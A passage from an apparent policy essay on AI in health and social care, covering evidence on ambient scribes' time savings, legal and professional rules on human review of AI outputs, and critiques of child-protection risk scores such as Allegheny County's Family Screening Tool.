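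Even these savings may be overstated. *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods* (Czajkowski, Breimer and colleagues, 2026) covered four American trials, including the one at UCLA, and concluded that none had reported a total time that included editing the AI's draft. The Swedish review rated two of the trials, including UCLA's, at high risk of bias and the other two at an unacceptably high risk.

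### Why the pilots look better

The UCLA trial helps explain the gap between savings of around 10% and savings of 63%. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But doctors in the control group, who had no scribe, also got faster by 18 seconds. A before-and-after pilot would have shown the full 41 seconds as the software's effect, when only about 23 were due to it.

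The choice of participants can also make a tool look more effective than it is. One trial in the Swedish review recruited 23 paediatricians who had room to reduce the time they spent on notes. People picked because their recent figures are bad tend to improve even without help, since part of the bad result was usually bad luck. Evaluators can detect this with a control group, but in a before-and-after pilot they would credit the improvement to the tool.

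Many pilots also rely on staff's own estimates of the time they saved. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Yet most clinicians surveyed reported saving hours a week on work outside clinic hours. Some staff also never answer the final survey, and those who gave up on the tool are probably less likely to respond. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, reviewed 23 non-randomised studies and found incomplete follow-up in about half.

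Swindon's figure could still be roughly right. The UCLA doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the trial measured the effect of offering a scribe, which is smaller than the effect of using one. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes instead of 16. In consultations simulated for *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, the scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%, which is more than Swindon claims. A Care Act assessment also took hours to write, while a UCLA note took less than five minutes, so there is more time for the software to save. But Swindon's pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show that the figure is right.

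Before-and-after studies don't always exaggerate benefits. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, time spent on notes rose by about 7 minutes among clinicians without scribes, so a before-and-after comparison could have understated the benefit. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. This was a smaller drop than the one in exhaustion in Wisconsin's randomised trial, although before-and-after studies would be expected to show larger effects. The two studies used different measures, and people in a randomised trial still know whether they have the scribe, which may affect their answers about how they feel.

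### Harm from waiting and harm from releasing

Suppose a health service has a diagnostic tool with an 80% chance of being useful. If it is useful, it will prevent 100 serious harms a year. If it is faulty, it will cause 200 a year, and the service will take a year to notice and withdraw it. The service can release the tool everywhere today, or spend a year testing it without exposing any patients. The tests would catch a faulty tool 80% of the time, and we assume for simplicity that they would never reject a useful one.

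Waiting gives up the harms that a useful tool would have prevented in that year, which is 0.8 × 100, or 80 on average. It avoids the harms from a faulty tool that the tests would have caught, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 200, or 32. So the cautious choice leads to 48 more serious harms. (These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.)

| Change to the example | Harm from waiting a year | Harm avoided by testing | Better choice |
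|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 32 | Release now |
| The service takes three years to notice a fault | 80 | 96 | Test first |
| The tool has a 60% chance of being useful | 60 | 64 | Test first, narrowly |
| A useful tool prevents 20 harms a year | 16 | 32 | Test first |
| The service takes three years to notice a fault, and tests catch only 40% of faulty tools | 80 | 48 | Release now |

With the original probabilities, testing first is better only if a faulty tool would do more than five times as much harm before its withdrawal as a useful one would prevent in a year. That condition is demanding, so the argument for speed deserves to be taken seriously, but the argument depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices a fault. If the service could notice and withdraw a faulty tool within a month, a year of testing would avoid fewer than three harms. Supporters of fast release should therefore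 want very good monitoring, because their case is much weaker for a service that can't monitor its tools.

The calculation also favours tools that directly prevent a lot of harm, and transcription tools may not. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with scribes saw 0.49 more patients a week. For 1,000 clinicians working 46 weeks a year, that is about 22,500 extra visits. If one extra visit in 1,000 prevented a serious harm, scribes would prevent about 23 a year, close to the fourth row of the table. But a faulty scribe would probably do less damage than a faulty diagnostic tool, and if it caused fewer than 100 harms in that row, releasing it now would again be the better choice.

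### Whether saved time reaches the people served

Critics reply that evaluators know much more about how AI tools affect staff time than about how they affect patients and clients. Czajkowski and colleagues found no randomised evidence on whether AI drafts were more or less accurate than notes made in other ways. The UCLA researchers themselves call for studies of the quality, cost and experience of care.

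Employers can also benefit from the time saved. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each clinician with an AI scribe brought in an extra $167 a month from visits. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35 as use of the AI spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Patients benefit from this money only if the hospital spends it on their care.

Supporters of faster adoption argue that staff wellbeing affects patients, since exhausted doctors make more mistakes and are more likely to quit. They can also cite interviews with 20 patients in Wisconsin, who described clinicians as more attentive and their notes as easier to read. However, the researchers had invited 856 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually positive. When professional coders in Wisconsin rated how well notes supported the diagnoses on the bill, they gave notes made with the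 scribe 6.87 out of 10 and human-written notes 5.94. A note can support the billed diagnosis and still list the wrong medicine, but the scores suggest that human-written notes have faults too.

For tools that look for disease or check a clinician's decisions, advocates can cite studies that measured cancers or errors directly, such as MASAI in Swedish breast screening and the work at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. For transcription tools, they can argue more simply that saving a tired social worker an hour is worthwhile even if the client notices no difference. That seems right as long as the client is no worse off, which someone has to check.

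Checking a tool's effects need not slow its adoption. A council usually can't train all its teams at once, so some will get the tool months before others anyway. If it drew lots for the order, as UW Health did with its clinicians, it could compare the teams that had the tool with those still waiting. It could count the hours of care people received and the complaints they made, as well as the minutes their social workers saved.

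## The case for a professional deciding every case

Defenders of professional judgement want a named professional to decide every case, even if the tool did well in its pilot and is right more often than the staff. They reason from the individual case, while trials and monitoring measure how a tool performs across many people.

People often confuse requiring human review of each output with requiring that a person make the final decision, whatever software contributed to it. An agency can meet either requirement without the other. A social worker may decide how many hours of care a client gets after reading only a summary that nobody has checked, or a staff member may check every summary while a formula turns it into hours. Four arguments support having a professional decide every case, but they don't all support the same requirement.

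### Facts that never reach the record

A social worker on a home visit may notice that a boy goes quiet when his stepfather walks in, or learn that a neighbour takes the children whenever their mother is unwell. Software that works from the council's files can't use either fact until somebody records it. A professional who has met the family can therefore correct a prediction that was reasonable given the files but wrong about the family.

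The argument for having a professional decide every case depends on the professional having met the person concerned. A manager who approves care packages from a screen sees the same files as the software, and probably reads fewer of them. The argument is also weaker in some parts of medicine. Someone who examines retinal photographs usually has only the image and a few lines about the patient, so the software lacks little that they have.

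Extra knowledge also has to be good enough to act on. Suppose a tool recommends for or against an investigation in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 150 of them, and screeners overrule it in 100 cases. If the tool was wrong in 60 of those 100, the screeners fix 60 errors and create 40, so total errors fall to 130. If it was wrong in only 40, they fix 40 and create 60, so total errors rise to 170. The screeners in the second example do know something, because the tool is wrong in 40% of the cases they overrule, compared with 15% overall, but overruling it still increases errors.

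If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the tool helps only when the tool is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. But if missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless investigation, a screener should overrule a recommendation to do nothing whenever the chance of danger is above one in five. An agency could also ask staff to overrule a tool when they know a fact that it didn't have, and to be more hesitant when they only interpret the same facts differently.

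For transcription tools, this argument supports review of every output. The worker who was in the room may be the only person who can tell that a note omits a woman's remark that she no longer cooks, and the worker should check the note while she still remembers the visit. A call screener can't redo the calculation behind a risk score. She can only weigh the score against what she knows, so for risk scores the argument supports a human decision.

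### Someone who has to answer for it

The Scottish Social Services Council, which regulates Scotland's care workforce, warns workers in *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) that "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." A regulator can strike a social worker off its register, a penalty that software can't face. Defenders of having a professional decide every case expect the risk of being struck off to make people careful. Having a professional decide also gives the person affected someone to question.

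By itself, this argument supports having a human make each decision, or at least answer for it. It does not require anyone to read every output, since a hospital can answer for a tool's mistakes much as it answers for faulty equipment. How the law divides the blame is a separate matter. Accountability also does little good when the professional had no real chance to catch the error, as when a doctor has 20 seconds to approve each note. The doctor is then responsible for the note, but signing it does not make the patient any safer.

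In 2026, an English family court had to consider how much weight to give a professional's acceptance of responsibility. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the case, Cornwall Council v M and F, in *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026). The council wanted care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports. She did not disclose in her original report that she had used AI. She later explained that Microsoft Copilot had helped her organise information and draft, that it had done none of the analysis, and that she had verified everything and kept full professional responsibility.

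Two of her later reports still contained Copilot's comments on its drafts, including one that described a version as shorter and more likely to withstand cross-examination. In the witness box she said that Copilot had produced the whole of one report from her notes, but maintained that it expressed her opinion. The court placed no significant weight on her evidence. It was concerned that Copilot had written the evidence instead of only helping to present it, and it also found that her evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought.

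The judge distinguished this from low-risk uses such as transcription and spelling. In another case that year, Abbott v MOD, a court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. Both rulings suggest that a professional's signature on a document is not enough when someone's family or claim depends on the reasoning in it. The professional has to be able to explain that reasoning under questioning, which is hard if she first saw it in a finished draft.

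### Hearing the person out

A mother who learns that the council has recorded three missed appointments can explain that the letters went to her old flat, but this helps her only if the listener can change the decision. She may need someone who will ring the clinic, or who has the authority to decide that the usual rule is unfair in her case. A chatbot could process her explanation and might even revise a draft because of it, but few agencies would want to give software that authority.

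The hearing doesn't always have to come before the decision. If a council wrongly refuses someone a grab rail, an appeal that corrects the mistake in a week may be enough. An appeal isn't enough when the harm is hard to undo, as when a child goes into care, or when the person is unlikely to complain. A man with dementia, for example, may never find out that a tool has halved his visits. In those cases the argument supports having a person decide before anything happens. It is a much weaker argument for reviewing decisions in people's favour, because someone who gets the care they asked for usually has nothing to contest.

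Agencies tend to forget that the client or patient can also read the summary of a conversation and correct it. This would not work for everyone, but it needs no new technology, and they have the strongest reason to get the summary right.

### Duties that software can't owe

Professionals have obligations that software does not. Doctors owe their patients confidentiality and honesty about mistakes. A social worker who thinks a care package is unsafe can refuse to recommend it, and can go to the regulator if her manager insists. If a council under financial pressure quietly raises the level of need at which people qualify for help, a tool will immediately apply the new level to everybody. Social workers might apply it too, but some would object, and one might tell a journalist.

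This is a good reason to keep professionals involved in decisions about who gets help. It doesn't require them to read every output, since they could spot a harsher threshold from a sample of cases. The argument also depends on their employers letting them object.

A duty of care can even count against compulsory review. If software reads a type of scan better than the available doctor, she serves her patients badly by rereading every image and overruling the software out of pride. She might help them more by choosing a good tool and watching how it performs.

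Some defenders make a stronger claim, that it is wrong to leave certain decisions to a machine even if it would make fewer mistakes. Parents who may lose a child can reasonably want the decision to come from people who understand what that loss means. No trial can refute this, because it isn't a claim about accuracy. But if human decision-makers wrongly removed ten more children in every thousand cases than a machine would, those ten families would lose a child to preserve everyone's right to a human decision. Defenders of this view ought to say how many such mistakes would be too many. The view is more persuasive for a small number of grave decisions than for appointment letters.

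### What carers thought of an unchecked note

These arguments are partly about what people are owed, and Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) sought the views of people who might be affected. Their paper, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, reports an experiment with 1,102 carers in England, recruited through an online panel, after excluding 25 others who failed an attention check. Half had cared for someone who had gone through a needs assessment, and a tenth had gone through one themselves.

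Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions of a story about Alex, who has a long-term health condition and trouble moving around. In every version, a social worker visits Alex at home for about an hour, and Alex becomes tearful. In the first, the social worker types notes on a laptop. In the second, software records the conversation, an AI tool summarises it, and the social worker checks the summary and corrects it if necessary. In the third, the social worker uses the summary without checking it against the recording.

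The carers then said whether they agreed with nine statements about the fairness of the process. For six of these statements, the table shows the percentage of carers who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Human notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| Was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
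| Gave Alex enough control | 18 | 6 | −44 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 53 | 15 | −3 |
| Collected only the minimum information | 18 | 9 | 15 |

In all three versions, the social worker decides what Alex needs. The unchecked version removes human review but keeps this human decision, so the experiment compares the two requirements directly. Carers rated the unchecked version below the other two on eight of the nine statements. They evidently didn't think a human decision at the end made up for an unchecked summary.

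The checked AI notes did about as well as human notes on six statements. (The article's text gives five, but its list and statistics show six.) Human notes did better on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. Checking the summary can do little about these, because the recording has already happened. Some people may mind being recorded more than others. The British Association of Social Workers' article *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reports workers' concerns about recording people with bad memories of police interviews.

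The study measured how fair the process seemed, not whether checked notes were more accurate. It also described an ideal check, in which the social worker reads the summary and corrects every error. Real reviewers miss things, so the carers' approval of checking may not extend to a hurried skim. The third version may also have made the lack of a check unusually obvious, since agencies don't normally announce that nobody has looked at a note. Meers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not representative of carers.

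Carers' written comments ran to almost 46,000 words. Even the most enthusiastic carers, one of whom thought AI would be fairer because it has "no bias", did not ask to remove the human check. Others were broadly in favour but wanted Alex to give consent, receive a copy of the summary and have a chance to correct it. The most resistant doubted that software could pick up on tone of voice or emotion. They mostly objected to using AI in social care, and few opposed it everywhere.

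### What British guidance asks of the reviewer

The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) presents England's guidance of 20 November 2026 as the joint position of that department and the Department of Health and Social Care. The guidance consists of a main document and a quick guide for practitioners. It is mainly for councils, but the departments intend its principles for other social care providers too. They describe it as a foundation and expect to add resources.

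The guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement of the guidance, Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, said that practitioners' professional judgement should stay central, while "organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This division of responsibility matters for accountability because employers decide how many notes a social worker has to check in a day, even if she has promised to check every one.

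The guidance is non-statutory, so a council can depart from it more easily than from statutory guidance, which it needs a good reason not to follow.

The ministers' announcement promotes several uses, including transcription, translation and "identifying gaps in support". The last is close to the judgement a social worker makes in an assessment. If a tool lists four gaps, she can check each one, but she will notice a fifth only if she thinks of it herself. Requiring her to review the output therefore does little to catch gaps the tool missed.

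More specific guidance may follow, and the Department of Health and Social Care is funding work at the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), a charity, to inform it. According to SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), participants in sessions in July and August 2026 did not want the sector to avoid AI. Their concerns included professional accountability, whether people had the mental capacity to consent, and "inference", meaning software drawing conclusions that nobody stated.

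Other guidance already requires someone to check particular kinds of text, such as AI-written care plans. The Department of Health and Social Care published the rule on care plans in September 2026, and it also acknowledges there is little evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised ones. Checking a plan for accuracy won't necessarily make it personalised, because every line can be correct and the plan can still describe almost anybody of the same age.

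NHS England first published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025, and the main text reached a third version in July 2026. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, anyone who uses a scribe must check its notes and letters before adding them to the patient's record, and remains responsible for keeping that record correct. This is human review in the strict sense, since it applies to every note.

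A clinician can check an AI scribe's note against memory or against the recording. Checking from memory is quick but can miss details that a busy clinician has forgotten. Listening again to an hour's conversation can take another hour and use up the time the scribe saved. An employer that wants both accuracy and time savings might ask clinicians to compare the note with the full recording in a sample of cases, and whenever the note will affect someone's care.

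Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* asks that staff's experience and judgement always take precedence and that staff make the final decisions. The principles of Scotland's regulator, adapted from Welsh guidance, tell workers to check AI recommendations before acting on them, never to use AI as their only source of information, and to get consent from the people they support. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) encourages every organisation to have a multidisciplinary AI oversight group.

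The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and adult social care in England, published its first formal statement on AI on 21 May 2026, according to VODG, an association of disability charities. The statement, *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, links its expectations to regulations that CQC already enforces and asks organisations for clear ways to deal with harm that AI causes.

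### The profession's own standards

Social Work England's professional standards date from 2019, before generative AI reached social work. They require social workers to use their professional judgement and to keep accurate records that show how they reached their decisions. If a worker pastes in an accurate summary written by software, the record may still not show how she reached her decision. Bromley Council tells staff in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its procedures for adult services, that AI should not replace professional judgement. Social Work England says that one aim of its 2025 research was to find out which of its standards AI might affect.

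The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the professional body, wants rules for using AI more than a ban on it. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* describes BASW's guide to generative AI, which warns of invented information and bias, especially in general-purpose tools. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy and research, said that social workers would come across AI when searching online, even if their employers hadn't introduced it. Opinion among members varies. Among the writers featured with BASW's *AI, social work and our shared future* (2025), Andrew Reece asks for clear guidance on acceptable and unacceptable uses, and Christian Kerr defends human intelligence "(and fallibility)".

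A discussion in BASW's *Social Work Policy Panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) ruled out open, publicly available AI platforms for casework because they are not secure. It also raised the concern that workers may rely on a tool instead of thinking for themselves ("cognitive offloading"), which would weaken professional judgement as a safeguard. The risk is greatest for the least experienced. Social workers learn to recognise a good assessment partly by writing poor ones, so if new staff only correct drafts, in ten years there may be fewer people who can tell when a draft is wrong. Employers could reduce that risk by having trainees write some assessments from scratch.

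It is also unclear how much checking is enough. According to BASW's article on inaccuracies, the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for research into how much oversight a human reviewer needs to provide.

### When human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

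Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't escape the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The employee's involvement must be more than token, and they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants often couldn't get an explanation of their score, because the agency wouldn't have to give one and the bank might not be able to.

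The court was dealing with credit, but its reasoning could extend to an agency that scores families or patients. If staff nearly always follow the score, the important decision may have happened before any of them opened the file. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, since staff would also agree with a very accurate tool, but it gives the agency a reason to check whether staff would notice a bad score.

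The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law in June 2025. The provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or health. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but are not bound by it.

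The Act makes it easier for many organisations to make solely automated decisions. In general, they can now do so if they tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. But the Act keeps a much stricter rule for significant decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. These generally need explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Most decisions about treatment or adult care involve health data, so the stricter rule will usually apply. It might not apply to a score that a council built only from housing, school attendance and benefit records, even if the score concerned something as serious as a family's risk of harming a child.

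Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

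Neither article requires a person to review each output of a health or care tool. The Act does require this for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could therefore have required case-by-case review for tools that help decide who gets care, but chose not to.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date has moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

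### Laws that reserve decisions

Some American states have been more direct. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, after considering the patient's clinical history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment.

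The law lets insurers approve requests automatically. This closely follows the argument about hearing people out, since patients rarely want to contest an approval. It also preserves most of the software's speed. An insurer that approves 90% of requests by machine needs doctors for only the other 10%, though it would have to check that the software doesn't send them too many patients.

In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. The law also requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan or recommendation that AI produces. Therapists may still use AI for administration and notes, but they need written consent if the software records or transcribes a session.

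According to Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans*, school staff in England may similarly use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs, but should not leave it to decide whether a pupil has such a need. Contributions to a pupil's statutory education, health and care plan need significant professional review.

The idea also has support outside the professions. On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented ten non-binding principles for AI, developed after discussions with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI* reports that the principles keep humans responsible for decisions with serious consequences, such as those about access to healthcare. They don't specify whether a person must review each case or only be accountable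 for the system.

Each of these rules reserves a different set of decisions, but the ones below recur. Two of them rest on laws from the 1980s that are not about AI.

| Decision | Who must take or approve it | Example | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or reducing care | A qualified clinician | California's SB 1120, for health insurers | Yes |
| Choosing treatment | A licensed professional | Illinois's 2025 law, for therapy | Yes |
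| Deciding whether someone has a recognised need | Professional staff | Guidance for English schools | No |
| Placing a child in care by court order | A court | Children Act 1989, England and Wales | Yes |
| Detaining someone for mental health treatment | Usually two doctors and an approved mental health professional | Mental Health Act 1983, England and Wales | Yes |
| Adding an AI-written note to a health record | The person who used the tool | NHS England's guidance | Guidance |

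Most of these decisions take something away from a person or are difficult to reverse. The health record is the exception, and it is on the list because other professionals will rely on it when they make the other decisions.

A rule that a professional must decide every case does not control what the professional sees first. Under statutory guidance in England, a council social worker should decide within one working day how to respond to a referral about a child. The council could put a risk score at the top of her screen, and she would still formally make the decision.

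## The case against risk scores in child protection

Some critics don't want the social worker to see the risk score at all. They think it measures the wrong thing, so careful testing doesn't reassure them. Her right to overrule the score doesn't reassure them either, because she has already seen it by then.

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks wrote about Allegheny County's tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018) and called this kind of prediction "poverty profiling". NCCPR (2019), an American campaign group, says that the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who sits on its board, extends the argument to race. Emily Keddell, who researches social work in New Zealand, has argued that child protection data reflect how often adults hurt children, but also how closely agencies watch families and how inconsistently staff make decisions.

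Critics of risk scores distrust the records the scores are based on. No agency has a list of every child who suffered harm. Agencies have records of calls, investigations and removals, which show what callers and officials did. These records miss harm that nobody reports and include malicious reports about safe families.

Suppose an agency covers 1,000 children in poor families and 1,000 in well-off ones, and 50 in each group suffer serious harm. Poor families deal with more officials who might report them, so the agency learns of 60% of the harm in poor families and 20% in the others. Its records show 30 harmed children in the first group and 10 in the second. Software trained on those records will rate poor children as three times as likely to suffer harm, although the true risk is equal. Checking its predictions against more of the agency's records won't expose the error, because those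 records have the same gap. If the agency responds by investigating more poor families, it will find more of the harm there, and the next version of the software will be trained on records with an even wider gap.

Poverty puts parents under strain and probably raises the risk of some kinds of harm. But the agency's records alone can't show how much of the gap between poorer and better-off families reflects a real difference in risk.

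Critics also think a score changes how staff see a family, even when a person makes the decision. A screener who hears that a toddler was alone in a garden may think it was a single lapse. If she also sees a high risk score, she may treat the same report as part of a pattern. Allegheny County does not give the score to the investigators who visit the home, so as not to bias them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The same bias would probably affect call screeners too.

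In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and basing decisions about them on those predictions. They examined eight such systems, including Allegheny's, and identified seven recurring flaws that better engineering can't easily fix. One is that developers predict whatever the data contain, which may differ from what the agency cares about. Another is that a correct prediction may not show what to do. For example, a child who is very likely to enter foster care may gain nothing from a fifth investigation. Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws.

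In the abstract of their 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail on their own terms. That claim can be tested, and a score that made children safer without widening disparities would answer much of it. Roberts objects to the child welfare system itself, which she sees as a way of policing Black families, and in *Torn Apart* (2022) she argues for abolishing it. If she is right, a more accurate score would only make a harmful system more efficient.

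### How the Allegheny tool works

By 2021, 26 American states had at least considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Researchers have studied Allegheny County's Family Screening Tool, which covers the Pittsburgh area, more than any other.

When someone reports a family, the software gathers hundreds of pieces of information about each person involved, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The information comes from the county's Data Warehouse, which held more than 640 million records on about a million people, the Associated Press reported. The records cover child welfare, mental health and drug services, juvenile justice, jail, public benefits and the largest school districts. They include a parent's use of public services but may not include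 therapy that a parent pays for privately.

The first version predicted each child's chance of entering foster care and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The screener saw only the highest score for the family. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 for foster care and 15 for another report, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. This family's score therefore reflects the chance of another report, which an angry neighbour can make even if no abuse has taken place. The county dropped the prediction of another report from the second version because it had a weaker link with serious abuse and neglect.

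Entering foster care is closer to what the county cares about, but it also depends on decisions by caseworkers and judges. The county doesn't consistently distinguish it from harm. It describes the score on one web page as predicting "future involvement in child welfare", and on a Department of Human Services page as estimating the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A screener who believes the second description will infer more from a high score than the model can support.

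Allegheny County must investigate the most serious reports whatever the score, so the tool matters mainly for the rest, which made up 79% of referrals in 2017 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). The screener considers the score along with the caller's allegation and consults a supervisor.

The software also sets a default decision for some families. If the score is high enough, the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report from the county's Department of Human Services. A year earlier, Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) gave the limits as a score below 11 and no child under 12, so the county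 appears to have widened the group it screens out by default.

A default makes the score more than advice, because staff have to act to override it. Even so, between December 2016 and November 2018 they agreed with only 61% of the automatic flags for investigation. In a survey described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), half of the call screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The others worried that it couldn't take account of a family's circumstances, such as help that was already working.

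### Accuracy and race in Allegheny

The county commissioned an evaluation from two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By this measure they found a "moderate" improvement in decisions to investigate, according to Child Welfare Monitor. The county's press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), also announced smaller racial disparities, but credited the tool together with "accompanying policy changes", which makes it hard to know how much the tool itself contributed.

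More fundamentally, critics object that this measure grades the agency by its own later actions. If investigators are harsher on poor families, sending investigators to more of those families will count as greater accuracy. Two months is also a short time to learn that a child was in danger.

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The table shows the share of children each method selected for investigation in cases where staff had a choice.

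| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone, 2016–18 (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff overruled the tool in ways that removed most of the extra gap it would have created. But they ended up almost where they had started, which is a modest result for a tool that supporters hoped would make decisions fairer. (The score alone would also have led to more investigations overall, which accounts for part of its larger gap. Even so, it would have selected Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for staff using it.)

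Defenders reply in City Journal that the comparison is strange, because the county never uses the score without human input. That is a fair defence of the county's practice, but it also means the county depends on its staff to correct the tool, and they might do this less if they were busier or trusted the score more.

Cheng and colleagues originally found the score alone to be 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Neither side should rely on this comparison, because correcting the data reversed its result.

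Other research is more favourable to the tool. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared changes in the affected cases with changes in others over the same period, and found that the tool reduced racial disparities in decisions to investigate, open a case and remove a child. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that a second Stanford evaluation also found smaller racial differences in outcomes, though policy again changed over the same period. Eiermann (2024) warned in *Sociological Science* that strong claims about how such tools affect families' contact with the state often rest on inconclusive evidence, a warning that applies to critics as well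 as supporters.

The county has since extended prediction to families nobody has reported. By September 2020 it was using a separate model for Hello Baby, a programme that offers support to parents of newborns, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020). An offer of help is much less threatening than an investigation, but a wary parent may not see it that way if it comes from the department that can take children away.

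### Weak predictions in England

In 2020 the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care published a test of machine learning in four English local authorities. The centre built models to predict outcomes such as whether a child's case would become more serious. It set a minimum accuracy for success in advance, and none of the models reached it. On average they missed about four in five of the children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong.

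This study is the best British evidence for the critics, because the researchers set the pass mark before seeing the results and published them even though the models failed. The models are old, and a single authority's records may contain too few serious cases to train a model well. Newer methods might extract more from the same files, but they would still lack any information that was never recorded.

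The test measured how well the software predicts, but a manager needs to know whether showing staff the score helps. Even a poor predictor could help if it drew their attention to something they would otherwise miss, and staff could do harm by trusting a good one too much. To find out, researchers have to give the score to some staff and withhold it from others.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

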